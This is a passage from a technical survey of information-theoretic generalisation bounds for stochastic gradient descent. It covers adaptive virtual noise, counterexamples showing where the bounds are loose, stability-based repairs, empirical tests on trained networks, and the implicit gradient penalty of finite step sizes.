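Neu and colleagues allow the virtual noise to have any covariance matrix fixed before training, so its variance can differ between directions. For directions that do not interact, with dispersion $j_i$ and curvature $\tau_i$, the best noise variance is proportional to $\sqrt{j_i/\tau_i}$. This replaces the product $\sum_ij_i\sum_i\tau_i$ in the cube-root bound with $\big(\sum_i\sqrt{j_i\tau_i}\big)^2$. With dispersions of 100 and 1 and curvatures of 1 and 100, the product falls from 10,201 to 400 and the bound by about two-thirds. If the curvatures are 100 and 1 instead, equal noise is best. Near a minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient covariance is close to the Hessian, so varying the noise by direction may improve the bound little there.

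The dispersions and curvatures are unknown before training and change during it. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the virtual noise's covariance at each step depend on earlier parameters, batches and gradients, but not on current or future randomness. The covariance could, for example, follow the running averages of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam keeps. SGD itself is unchanged. The new bound weights both the deviation from the population gradient and the gradient sensitivity by the inverse of the current covariance, so a deviation counts for less in a direction with more virtual noise.

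The difficulty is that the covariance now contains information about the data. The proof compares the noisy path with a reference path that has no access to the training set, so the reference cannot simply copy the covariance. If the actual covariance is $\Sigma$ and the reference uses $P$, the mismatch adds

$$\frac12\Big[\operatorname{tr}(P^{-1}\Sigma)-d-\log\det(P^{-1}\Sigma)\Big]$$

nats, the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same centre. For a million parameters, a difference of 1 per cent in every variance costs about 25 nats per step. Over 10,000 steps in the worked example, that alone would raise the bound to about 1.6. The cost disappears if the covariance is fixed in advance, comes from public information, or follows from the part of the path that the reference can observe. In other cases, adapting the noise improves the bound only if the saving in the trajectory and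 flatness terms exceeds this cost.

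## Proven limits of the bounds, and a reply

Counterexamples show how far these upper bounds can exceed the true generalisation gap. The main ones come from stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss is convex in the parameters, gradient norms are at most $L$, and the parameters stay inside a ball of radius $D$.

Gradient descent does well on this whole class. If it takes $n^2$ full-batch steps of size $D/(Ln^{3/2})$, a 2020 stability theorem by Raef Bassily and colleagues limits its generalisation gap to $8LD/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of parameters. Its excess risk is then at most about $8.5LD/\sqrt n$.

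Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, asked whether information-theoretic bounds can reach the same rate. They first adapted the bounds to this class, replacing the sub-Gaussian constant with $LD$:

$$\text{gap}\le LD\sqrt{\frac{2I(W;S)}{n}},\qquad \text{gap}\le LD\sqrt{\frac{8I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)}{n}}.$$

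The second bound uses conditional mutual information, which is defined for a training set formed by taking one example from each of $n$ pairs. For one specially constructed learning algorithm, both bounds are at most twice the true generalisation gap, but for gradient descent they can be far looser.

### Memorising every example without overfitting

In the simpler of their two problems, each example is a vector with a 1 in one of $d=2n^2$ positions, chosen at random, and 0 everywhere else. The loss is $-\langle w,z\rangle$, minus the parameter at the example's position, and $L=D=1$. Gradient descent starts at zero and moves in the direction of the average of the training examples. After $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$, the parameter is $1/\sqrt n$ at almost every position that a training example occupies and 0 at all the others. With 10,000 examples, about 10,000 of the 200 million parameters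 equal 0.01.

These parameters record which examples were in the training set. Given a pair of examples, anyone can check the parameters at their two positions to see which one gradient descent used. The conditional mutual information is therefore close to its maximum of 0.69 nats per pair, and the bound is about 2.35 for every large $n$. This bound is vacuous because the loss lies between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2. The true gap is only 0.01, since the training loss is −0.01 and the loss on new data is practically zero.

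Measuring only the information in the losses does not help, since a loss of −0.01 is enough to identify a training example. Bounds that treat each example separately also fail, as do the forecast bounds of Negrea and colleagues when adapted to this class.

Virtual noise would make the bound useful again here. Unlimited noise erases all the information but changes the average training loss by only about 0.01, because that loss is always close to zero. Haghifam and colleagues needed a more elaborate problem to show that the bound can fail even with virtual noise.

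### Why virtual noise can fail

In the second problem every coordinate of an example is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the loss is

$$\ell(w,z)=\sum_{i=1}^d z_iw_i^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^d z_iw_i+\max\{0,w_1,\dots,w_d\},$$

with a tiny positive $\lambda$. The parameters stay in the unit ball, and there are $d=1.5n^2\cdot2^n$ of them. Gradient descent takes $2n^2$ steps of size $1/(n\sqrt{5n})$ from zero. The theorem concerns large $n$, but $n=10$ illustrates the mechanism, with 153,600 parameters and 200 steps of size 0.014.

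About 150 coordinates, which Haghifam and colleagues call bad coordinates, happen to be 0 in all ten training examples. The first two terms of the loss hold the parameters on the other coordinates just below zero, but these terms vanish from the training loss on bad coordinates, where only the maximum affects the parameters. When several parameters tie for the maximum, its slope is not unique, and the construction uses a rule that lowers one of them at a time. By the end, the parameters are at −0.014 on every bad coordinate and practically zero on the rest.

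The parameters now list the bad coordinates, and that list reveals the training set, because a training example has a 0 at all 150 of them while a fresh example has a 1 at about half. The conditional mutual information is therefore again close to its maximum. The ordinary mutual information grows like $n^3$, since there are about $1.5n^2$ bad coordinates and identifying each one takes about $n$ bits.

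The model still generalises. Its training loss is practically zero, and its expected loss on new data is half the squared length of the parameter vector, about $0.15/n$, or 0.015 for ten examples. No parameters in the ball have an expected loss noticeably below zero, so the excess risk is also about 0.015.

To hide offsets of 0.014, the virtual noise must be about that large in each coordinate, which gives it a total length of 5.5 over 153,600 coordinates. Even after projection back into the unit ball, this noise raises the population loss from 0.015 to about 0.5. If the noise has a total length of only 0.1, the offsets are 55 times as large as the noise in one coordinate, and anyone can still read the list. As $n$ grows, the number of coordinates grows exponentially while the offsets shrink only like $n^{-3/2}$. For large $n$, therefore, no noise level can keep both the information and the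 change in loss small, even if it is chosen using the data distribution.

The theorem covers only Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, added to the final parameters, and it uses the sum of the absolute changes in the training and population losses. It therefore does not apply to the flatness term of Neu and colleagues, which uses the difference between the two changes. Haghifam and colleagues set that version aside because it becomes circular when the noise is unlimited. The theorem's learning problem is also far from practice, since it would need about $2\times10^{34}$ parameters for 100 training examples.

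### Every accurate learner

A different algorithm might avoid memorising. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, ruled this out for ordinary mutual information. The loss is the squared distance $\|w-z\|^2$, and each coordinate of an example is $\pm1/\sqrt d$ with an unknown bias. If an algorithm reaches excess risk $\varepsilon$ from $n$ examples on every distribution, then on some distribution

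$$I(W;S)\ge\frac{c\,d}{\varepsilon^5n^6}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The right side grows without limit as parameters are added, although the problem gets no harder. The constant $c$ in the proof is about $3\times10^{-29}$, however. With 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem guarantees a single nat only above $10^{42}$ parameters, so it is evidence about how the information scales with $d$ and not about any network that exists.

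The bounds for SGLD do not contain the dimension $d$, and Livni explains why this is not a contradiction. The noise would have to grow with $d$ to keep such a bound small, and training would then no longer reach a low loss. The guarantee of Pensia and colleagues has the same trade-off.

Conditional mutual information cannot exceed $0.69n$ nats, so Livni's argument does not apply to it. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that any learner with excess risk $\varepsilon$ has conditional mutual information of at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ on some distribution. The best learners need only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so at that sample size the generalisation bound stays at a constant while the excess risk goes to zero. For strongly convex losses, the lower bound on conditional mutual information and the number of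 examples needed are both of order $1/\varepsilon$, so the generalisation bound fails in the same way.

Their problem uses the loss $-\langle w,z\rangle$ and the same $\pm1/\sqrt d$ examples. A simple case shows why memorisation and a small generalisation gap go together. Suppose the coordinates are unbiased, with 10,000 examples and a billion parameters. The parameters that minimise the training loss point in the direction of the average training example. Their inner product with a training example is about 0.01, while with a fresh example it has mean zero and standard deviation about 0.00003. Each training example therefore stands out by about 300 standard deviations. The generalisation gap is the average excess over the training set, so it is only about 0.01, which is small compared with the range of the loss.

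Attias and colleagues turn this into an attack. An adversary who sees the parameters and knows the data distribution can, with constant probability, identify a constant fraction of the training set while almost never mistaking a fresh example for a training example.

The bounds still work at some sample sizes. A learner that needs 100 examples but has 10,000 can train on only 100. Its conditional mutual information is then at most 69 nats, and the bound is 0.24. Livni had noted that using only $\sqrt n$ of the examples gives a bound of order $n^{-1/4}$ that does not depend on dimension. Conditional mutual information can thus prove that these problems are learnable, but not at the best rate.

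| Result | Learners covered | Bounds that stay too large | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues, one-position examples | Full-batch gradient descent, no noise | Conditional, single-example and loss-based versions | $2n^2$ |
| Haghifam and colleagues, bad coordinates | Full-batch gradient descent, with or without Gaussian virtual noise | Ordinary and conditional mutual information, and two PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern single training sets | $1.5n^2\cdot2^n$ |
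| Livni | Every accurate learner | Ordinary mutual information and its single-example version | Information grows with $d$ |
| Attias and colleagues | Every accurate learner | Conditional mutual information and its single-example version | Order $n^2\log n$ |

A large information term therefore does not indicate poor generalisation. Reducing the information is sufficient for a small gap under the theorems' assumptions, but not necessary. In the problem of Attias and colleagues, the gradient of each example's loss is $-z$, which has length 1 at every parameter value. A penalty on any parameter-gradient norm is constant in this problem and does not affect training, yet the learner generalises.

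### Replies that combine information with stability

The bounds multiply the information by $LD$, which limits the size of the loss and does not shrink as $n$ grows. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Wang and Mao, 2023) identifies this factor as the cause of the failure and replaces it with a stability constant, which limits how much the loss can change when one training example changes. In the problem with one-position examples, that constant is at most $\sqrt{2/n}$. For 10,000 examples, the new bound is about 0.06, while the true gap is 0.01. The stability constant alone limits the gap to 0.014, so in this problem the information term makes the bound looser.

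Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, changed the virtual perturbation instead. They developed the method to get tighter bounds for trained networks, and it starts from an elementary inequality:

$$\min_a\mathbb{E}_X[f(X,a)]\ge\mathbb{E}_X\big[\min_af(X,a)\big].$$

Suppose two training runs are equally likely. Perturbing one direction gives a penalty of 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, and perturbing another direction gives 5 and 1. Using the same direction for both runs gives an average penalty of 3, while choosing the better direction for each run gives 1. Neu and colleagues fix the distribution of the virtual noise before training, which corresponds to using the same direction for both runs. Peng and colleagues let the perturbation depend on everything random in the run, including the training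 set, the batches and the whole path, and call the result an omniscient trajectory. As with Partohaghighi's adaptive noise, the proof must account for the information about the data that the perturbation carries.

For convex problems they treat one example at a time. Let $Z_{-i}$ be the training set without example $i$, and $\Delta_i$ the shift applied to the final parameters. Then

$$\text{gap}\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(LD\sqrt{2I(W+\Delta_i;Z_i\mid Z_{-i})}+2L\,\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_i\|\Big).$$

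They shift $W$ to $\mathbb{E}[W\mid Z_{-i}]$, the average of the final parameters over all possible replacements for example $i$. Given the other examples, this point does not depend on $Z_i$, so the information term is exactly zero and only the penalty for the shift remains. In the problem with one-position examples, the shift essentially erases a single entry of 0.01, and the bound is 0.02.

For gradient descent on the whole class, the theorem of Bassily and colleagues limits the length of the move, which gives

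$$\text{gap}\le8L^2\eta\sqrt T+\frac{8L^2\eta T}{n}.$$

With the step size and number of steps given at the start of this section, this bound is $16LD/\sqrt n$. It has the right rate but is twice what the stability theorem gives directly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the information-theoretic parts vanish and that they don't know whether a less flexible perturbation would have been enough.

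The result also does not remove the memorisation, since gradient descent still produces parameters that reveal its training set. For each example there is a nearby point that contains no information about that example, but it may still contain everything about the other $n-1$. Nobody could compute this point in practice, because the average requires the true data distribution. Peng and colleagues extend the argument to other accurate learners that also come close to minimising the training loss.

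*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) repairs the conditional bound without a stability theorem. The method projects the parameters onto a few random directions, adds noise to the projection, and counts only the information that remains. One direction is enough for the problems from Livni and from Attias and colleagues. With the linear loss, the bound is $8LD/\sqrt n$ for every algorithm and every data distribution. The method does repair the framework, but these problems hardly need it, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $LD/\sqrt n$ in one line for a linear loss.

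For any learner on the linear problem, Sefidgaran and colleagues also construct a single companion model that does not memorise and has nearly the same expected generalisation gap. An adversary who identified a constant fraction of the companion's training data would, with at least the same probability, mistake some fresh example for training data. This is consistent with the attack of Attias and colleagues, because their theorem requires bounded parameters and the companion's parameters can have a very large norm.

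The repaired bound for gradient descent contains no noise level, and it grows with $L^2$ and with the step size. It therefore still supports keeping gradients small on convex problems, but the argument relies on stability, as in the work of Hardt and colleagues. Since $L$ again limits the gradient norm at all parameter values, clipping can enforce this limit only if the stability proof also holds for the clipped updates, which need not be gradients of any convex loss.

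## Measurements of the bounds on trained networks

The counterexamples come from specially constructed problems, and the bounds may do better on ordinary networks. Several groups have therefore computed the terms of the bounds during real training and compared them with the measured generalisation gap. Most of the networks are small image models, because the estimates need repeated training runs and, for some bounds, per-example gradients or the Hessian.

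| Study | Networks and data | How the researchers estimated the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Negrea and colleagues | SGLD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, batches of 100 or 200 | Averages over 20 to 50 runs; for the complete bound, 10 simulations with 10 inner simulations each |
| Wang and Mao | SGD on MNIST (one hidden layer of 512 units) and CIFAR-10 (AlexNet), batches of 60 | One fixed starting point, gradient variance from a single batch at each step, Hessian trace at the end |
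| Dong and colleagues | SGD and SGLD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 100 runs, each on a random part of the data |
| Peng and colleagues | SGD with momentum on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | Six runs per setting from one starting point, each on a different sixth of the training images |
| *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* | SGLD on artificial data, Adam on three image datasets | Average squared batch gradient norms |

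### Gradient norm against gradient incoherence

In every network that Negrea and colleagues measured, the squared gradient incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared batch gradient norm. A bound that is the square root of a sum of such terms would be 10 to 100 times smaller with incoherence in place of the gradient norm. The vacuous bound of 2.2 from the worked example would fall to between 0.022 and 0.22.

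But part of this factor arises because the two proofs account for the size of the dataset differently. When a batch of 100 contains the held-out example, that example supplies only a hundredth of the batch gradient. The squared incoherence is then about $V/b^2$ on average, while the squared batch gradient norm is at least about $V/b$, so a ratio of 100 appears even if the gradients have no common component for the forecast to remove. The bound based on gradient norms accounts for the small influence of one example separately, by dividing by $n$.

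Comparing the complete bounds is fairer. On MNIST, the new bound was clearly smaller than the path-based bound of Mou and colleagues and stayed informative for many more epochs (passes through the training data).

In these runs, heavier noise reduced both the bound and the gap but raised the error on new data. After five epochs, a run with light noise had a training error of 3.21 per cent and a gap of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 5.18 per cent and 0.16 points for a run with heavier noise. The error on new data therefore rose from about 4.1 to 5.3 per cent. The bound was also smaller for an initial step size of 0.0008 than for 0.002, although the gaps after six epochs were almost the same, at 1.1 and 1.0 points respectively.

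Bounds based on gradient variance can still be far too large. Dong and colleagues found that one such bound for SGLD exceeded the measured gap by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They used repeated runs to estimate how much information each step reveals, and concluded that using gradient variance instead overestimates this by a factor of 10 to 100. Another part of the excess seems to come from the sub-Gaussian constant $R$, which they set to half the range of the batch losses during training. That range includes the high losses at the start, whereas the losses of a trained network vary much less. Their own bound, which uses the gradient covariance, was more than five times smaller than Wang and Mao's on MNIST with partly random labels.

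### Width, label noise and the limits of one training set

A bound that is too large may still rank networks correctly. Wang and Mao tested their cube-root bound on the MNIST network and on AlexNet, an early convolutional network for images. They varied the networks' width and the fraction of labels replaced at random in both the training and test data. The bound followed the trend of the gap in all four experiments. It fell as the networks became wider, whereas classical bounds usually grow with model size.

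This agreement does not show that gradient variance causes the gap, because random labels could increase both separately. They widen the gap because the network has to memorise them, and they probably raise the gradient variance because each wrongly labelled example has a gradient in a direction that few other examples share.

The plotted values also differ from the quantities in the theorem. The dispersion $J_t$ is an average over training sets and starting points, but Wang and Mao used one starting point and estimated the variance from one batch at a time, which leaves out the differences between runs. They separately trained the MNIST network 20 times with different random seeds on a tenth of the data. Early in training, the dispersion was much larger than the batch gradient's deviation from the population gradient at the current parameters, and the two became similar only later. If including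 the differences between runs made the sum of dispersions ten times larger, the cube-root bound would roughly double.

The choice of $R$ raises a similar problem. Wang and Mao set $R$ to half the range of the per-example losses observed during training, but the theorem needs a constant that also covers new examples, whose losses can be higher. The resulting numbers are useful for comparing runs but are not guaranteed upper bounds on the gap.

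### Gradient variance during memorisation

Wang and Mao also tracked the gradient variance during training. With noisy labels, it went through three phases. First it fell quickly and stayed low, while training and test accuracy rose together. Then it climbed to a peak as the two accuracies diverged and the network began to memorise wrong labels. Finally it fell again, while the network continued to overfit until training accuracy reached its maximum and test accuracy reached its minimum.

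The gradient variance becomes negligible in the last phase, once a network fits every label, right or wrong. Low variance at the end of training can therefore mean either that the network has learned the pattern in the data or that it has memorised the noise. The bound distinguishes the two cases better than the final variance does, because it sums the variance over the whole run, including the peak.

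Whether the three phases appear depends on the data. With the original MNIST labels, the gradient variance only decreased. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, AlexNet's gradient variance still fell, rose and fell again, but test accuracy did not drop in the second phase. Wang and Mao suggest that memorising correct labels does not hurt performance on new data.

### Smaller batches, smaller gap, larger bound

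Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for 200 epochs with a range of batch sizes and step sizes, and left out runs whose training accuracy stayed below 95 per cent. Smaller batches reduced the generalisation gap but increased Wang and Mao's bound. The bound's flatness term followed the gap to some extent, but its trajectory term moved in the opposite direction. Wang and Mao had already found that smaller batches lowered the flatness term and raised the trajectory term in their own networks.

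This happens because, at a fixed number of epochs, halving the batch size doubles both the number of steps $T$ and the variance of each batch gradient, $V/b$. The expression inside the cube root contains $T\sum_tJ_t$. If the per-example variance stays the same and differences between runs are negligible, this term grows eightfold and the bound doubles. The bound would fall only if the product of the per-example variance and the Hessian trace shrank by more than a factor of eight.

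The trajectory term is so large partly because it adds up the squared errors of the batch gradients at each step, although the errors partly cancel in the parameters. If an epoch uses every example once and the parameters hardly move, the errors of its batches add up to zero. Another version of Neu and colleagues' bound accounts for this cancellation because it depends only on how far the final parameters spread around their average over many runs. Peng and colleagues found that its trajectory term was about 0.01, compared with about 1 in Wang and Mao's bound, and hardly changed with the batch size. A penalty that lowers the summed gradient variance may therefore mainly remove errors that would have cancelled anyway.

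The computed flatness terms are also unreliable. In Wang and Mao's bound for ResNet-18, the best virtual noise had an average variance of about 0.000015 per step. Over about 10,000 steps, this noise accumulates to a standard deviation of about 0.4 for every weight, whereas the weights in the network's largest layers typically start with a standard deviation near 0.02. The second-order expansion behind the bound is unlikely to describe the loss that far from the trained parameters.

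Peng and colleagues then used validation data to estimate and subtract the curvature of the population loss, which Wang and Mao's simplified bound leaves out. This curvature was orders of magnitude larger than that of the training loss, so the flatness term became negative, and choosing the best noise level gave a bound of minus infinity.

### A bound within a few per cent of the gap

Peng and colleagues' own bound, in which the virtual perturbation can depend on everything in the run, was only a few per cent larger than the true gap. It also rose and fell with the gap as they varied the batch size and step size. Its trajectory term was about $10^{-8}$, but still changed in the wrong direction when the step size changed.

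Nearly all of the bound consists of the penalty for shifting the final parameters by some amount $\Delta$. That penalty is the expected value of

$$\big[F_\mu(W)-F_S(W)\big]-\big[F_\mu(W+\Delta)-F_S(W+\Delta)\big],$$

the gap before the shift minus the gap after it. In the experiments on batch size and step size, Peng and colleagues set the constant that controls the shift to $10^9$. At that value, their formula moves each network's parameters almost exactly to the average over independent training runs, which they estimate from networks trained on other data. Since this average does not depend on the network's own training set, its expected gap is zero, and the penalty equals the gap that the theorem is supposed to bound.

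The close agreement is therefore nearly automatic. The result provides little evidence about gradient size or variance during training, because neither has much effect on the final number. Peng and colleagues name the bound's reliance on population gradients as its main limitation.

### Average gradient norms in diffusion models

*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* provides evidence that is more favourable to gradient norms. In its first experiment, a small network learned a mixture of nine Gaussian distributions in four dimensions. Training used full-batch SGLD with three noise levels, five step sizes and five dataset sizes from 512 to 8,192. The study compares the gap with

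$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta\beta q}{n}},$$

where $q$ is the squared full-batch gradient norm, averaged over the run. This quantity was larger than the gap but correlated well with it, especially when the noise was light. However, the formula contains $n$, and gaps usually shrink as datasets grow. The sixteenfold range of dataset sizes changes the quantity by a factor of four on its own, so some correlation would be likely even if every run had the same gradient norm.

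The second experiment used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter and injects no noise. The researchers treated batch noise as a substitute for injected noise and replaced $\beta$ with $b/\eta$. They then measured the resulting quantity, $b$ times the average squared batch gradient norm, over 200 steps at the end of training. It correlated strongly with the gap for models trained on 702 butterfly pictures or 1,020 flower pictures. On MNIST, the correlation was strong for most settings, and the exceptions were related to the training loss, which suggests that those models had not yet converged.

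The paper lists the losses of 16 flower models, trained with four batch sizes and four step sizes. The rank correlation between the gradient quantity and the gap is 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the correlation is 0.85 for the batch size alone, and 0.21 for the squared gradient norm without the factor $b$. The gradient quantity can therefore rank runs with different batch sizes mostly because it includes $b$.

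Among runs with the same batch size, larger gradients went with larger gaps in 23 of 24 pairs. But in every one of these pairs, the run with the larger gradients also had the smaller step size, so the experiment cannot show whether the gradients affected the gap or the step size changed both. Comparisons across batch sizes have a similar problem. Every run took 200,000 steps, so runs with batches of 128 trained for about 25,000 epochs, while those with batches of 4 trained for fewer than 800.

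### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) made correlations of this kind a standard test. The paper compared some 40 measures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Several measures of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, correlated well with the gap, while many measures based on the size of the weights did not. The measures included gradient variance after one epoch and near the end of training, when the cross-entropy loss was about 0.01. The later measurement was more informative in an analysis that held fixed the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient variance near the end of training captures a kind of flatness.

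They compared runs that differ in a single hyperparameter, such as the step size or the width, to keep one influential setting from dominating the result. Each comparison scores 1 if the measure and the gap put the two runs in the same order and −1 if they disagree, and the final score is an average. This average can hide consistent failures. For example, a measure that is always right about four hyperparameters and always wrong about a fifth scores 0.6 if all five count equally. In 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues showed that the apparent reliability of such measures depends strongly on the experimental conditions. This led later researchers to examine the errors for each hyperparameter separately.

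The comparison also led to a public competition to predict which networks generalise best. According to *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021), several entries beat the conventional measures by a large margin.

Wang, Gao and Calmon applied the same criteria to information-theoretic bounds. They trained 27 networks with three step sizes, three widths and three depths. On every criterion, their channel bound correlated better with the generalisation gap than the bound of Negrea and colleagues did. Both bounds depend on differences between gradients, so this comparison does not test whether gradient variance predicts the gap better than gradient norm does.

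Such a test would be difficult, since *Optimization Variance* (2021) found that the batch gradient norm and the gradient variance followed almost the same curve during training, as the measurements of Aach and colleagues would suggest. Gradient variance gave some indication of how well a network generalised, but a measure of how much batch noise changes the network's outputs was a better indicator.

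Gradient norms may also reflect performance on the training data more than on new data. In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025), the gradient norm had a correlation of 0.90 with training accuracy but only 0.24 with validation accuracy. For the gradients of the final classification layer alone, the correlations were 1.0 and about 0.48. These correlations are with accuracy rather than the generalisation gap, but they show how easily a gradient measure can track how far training has progressed instead of generalisation.

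Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, extended the comparison to corrupted and perturbed versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. The theorems do not cover these altered images, because they come from a different distribution. The study trained three kinds of convolutional network, and its measures included the variance of parameter gradients and the norms of both parameter and input gradients. Measures that predicted the gap on ordinary test images did not reliably predict it on altered ones. Measures of sharpness and of input gradients were among the best at picking the run with the smallest gap on altered images, but the ranking of the families of measures depended on the architecture. Nakai and colleagues also point out that choosing the smallest gap can favour a network that is less accurate on both the training and altered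 images.

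## Experiments that change the step size and batch size

If the gradients, number of steps and noise level stay the same, making the step size 16 times larger loosens the basic SGLD bounds by a factor of 16 and the cube-root bound for ordinary SGD by a factor of about six. Yet moderately large steps often give better accuracy on new data. So either larger steps also change the gradients, or the improvement comes from something the bounds don't include.

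### Sweeps over the step size

Smith and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at each of several constant step sizes, with batches of 32 and no momentum. Training accuracy peaked at a step size of 1/1024 and test accuracy at 1/64, 16 times larger. Because the larger step size gave lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy, the gap between the two accuracies must have been smaller, and faster optimisation cannot explain the gain in test accuracy. Each figure averages the best five of seven runs, using the highest test accuracy each run reached. This inflates all the results but is unlikely to have produced the sixteenfold difference in step size.

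In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) trained five-layer networks on MNIST with seven step sizes between 0.0005 and 0.5 and six widths. They compared networks that fitted the training data perfectly, measuring each when its test accuracy was highest. Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. Wider networks also had smaller gradients, but this is weaker evidence because Barrett and Dherin divide the squared gradient norm by the number of parameters, so their measure falls with width even if the norm stays the same.

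In Wang and Mao's networks, a larger step size moved the trajectory and flatness terms of the cube-root bound in opposite directions. Each run continued until the average training loss fell below 0.0001, so runs with smaller step sizes took more steps, which adds terms to the sum along the trajectory.

### The penalty hidden in finite steps

Barrett and Dherin explain the smaller gradients by comparing gradient descent with gradient flow, the continuous path whose velocity is $-\nabla F(w)$ at every moment, where $F$ is the training loss. Starting from $w_0$, gradient flow reaches after a time $\eta$ the point

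$$w_0-\eta\nabla F+\frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla F+O(\eta^3),$$

with the gradient and the Hessian $H$ taken at $w_0$. The last explicit term arises because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient descent step uses the gradient at $w_0$ throughout, so it ends at $w_0-\eta\nabla F$.

Now add a small correction $\eta f$ to the velocity of the flow and choose $f$ so that the flow passes through the point that gradient descent reaches. The corrected flow moves an extra distance $\eta^2f$ in the same time, so the terms of order $\eta^2$ cancel if

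$$f=-\frac12H\nabla F=-\frac14\nabla\|\nabla F\|^2.$$

The second equality holds because the gradient of $\|\nabla F\|^2$ is $2H\nabla F$. The corrected flow is therefore gradient flow on the modified loss

$$F(w)+\frac\eta4\|\nabla F(w)\|^2.$$

Gradient flow on the modified loss has an error of order $\eta^3$ over one step, compared with $\eta^2$ for flow on the original loss. Numerical analysts call the method of deriving such a modified flow backward error analysis.

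The algorithm never computes the extra term, which is a penalty only in comparison with gradient flow. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate hidden penalties by regressing the mismatch between weight updates and loss gradients on the gradient of a candidate penalty. For a single full-batch step, that mismatch is exactly zero. A test of Barrett and Dherin's term therefore needs to compare the training path with a continuous path, or with one made of much smaller steps.

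Smith and colleagues extended the derivation to SGD that uses every example once per epoch. Two batches are enough to show how it works. Let their losses be $F_1$ and $F_2$, with gradients $g_1,g_2$ and Hessians $H_1,H_2$. If SGD uses the first batch and then the second, the second gradient comes from a point that the first step has already moved, which adds $\eta^2H_2g_1$ to the final position. The opposite order adds $\eta^2H_1g_2$. The average over both orders is

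$$w_0-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}(H_2g_1+H_1g_2).$$

Gradient flow on the average loss for a time $2\eta$ would have $(H_1+H_2)(g_1+g_2)$ in the last bracket. SGD lacks the products $H_1g_1$ and $H_2g_2$, because no batch responds to its own step. Those missing products are half the gradients of $\|g_1\|^2$ and $\|g_2\|^2$. Matching terms as before, with any number of batches, gives the modified loss

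$$F(w)+\frac\eta4\cdot\frac bn\sum_{k=1}^{n/b}\|g_{B_k}(w)\|^2.$$

SGD thus penalises the mean squared batch gradient norm. Averaged over all ways of dividing the data into batches, the penalty is

$$\frac\eta4\|\bar g\|^2+\frac{\eta}{4b}\,\frac{n-b}{n-1}\,V.$$

The second term penalises the variance, and its strength depends on the ratio of step size to batch size. In image classifiers like those Aach and colleagues measured, this term dominates at ordinary batch sizes. Ordinary SGD therefore implicitly penalises the variance, which is the quantity in the better SGLD bounds, whereas full-batch training penalises only $\|\bar g\|^2$.

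The derivation covers the average position after an epoch, not any single run, and it assumes that the product of $\eta n/b$ and the curvature is small. Smith and colleagues themselves call this assumption extreme, and in the sweep above, $\eta n/b$ is about 24 at the best step size. The 2023 paper *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* avoids the assumption by analysing one step at a time. It shows that each step follows a flow on its own batch's loss plus $\frac\eta4$ times that batch's squared gradient norm. Because the batch changes from step to step, this analysis does not give one modified loss for the whole epoch.

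*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that the corresponding term for Adam involves a different norm, close to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, and that the term typically makes this norm harder to reduce.

### How large the effect is, and where the formula fails

For the loss $\frac12aw^2$, which has curvature $a$ and gradient $aw$, the hidden penalty is $\frac\eta4a^2w^2$, or $\eta a/2$ times the loss. Gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$ at every step. In the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by $e^{-\eta a}$ on the original loss and by $e^{-\eta a-(\eta a)^2/2}$ on the modified loss.

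| $\eta a$ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.018 |

The correction is very accurate when the step size multiplied by the curvature is 0.1, and still useful at 0.5. Above 1, gradient descent jumps across the minimum at every step, which no gradient flow in one dimension can do. At 2, gradient descent stops converging, but the modified flow converges faster than it does at smaller values.

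On this loss the penalty changes only the speed, because there is only one minimum. Barrett and Dherin use a two-parameter model that predicts $y$ as $abx$ to show how the penalty can affect which minimum training reaches. For $x=y=1$, the loss is $\frac12(1-ab)^2$, and every pair with $ab=1$ fits perfectly. The curvature at such a minimum is $a^2+b^2$. Since the squared gradient norm is $(a^2+b^2)(1-ab)^2$, the hidden penalty pushes training towards flatter minima.

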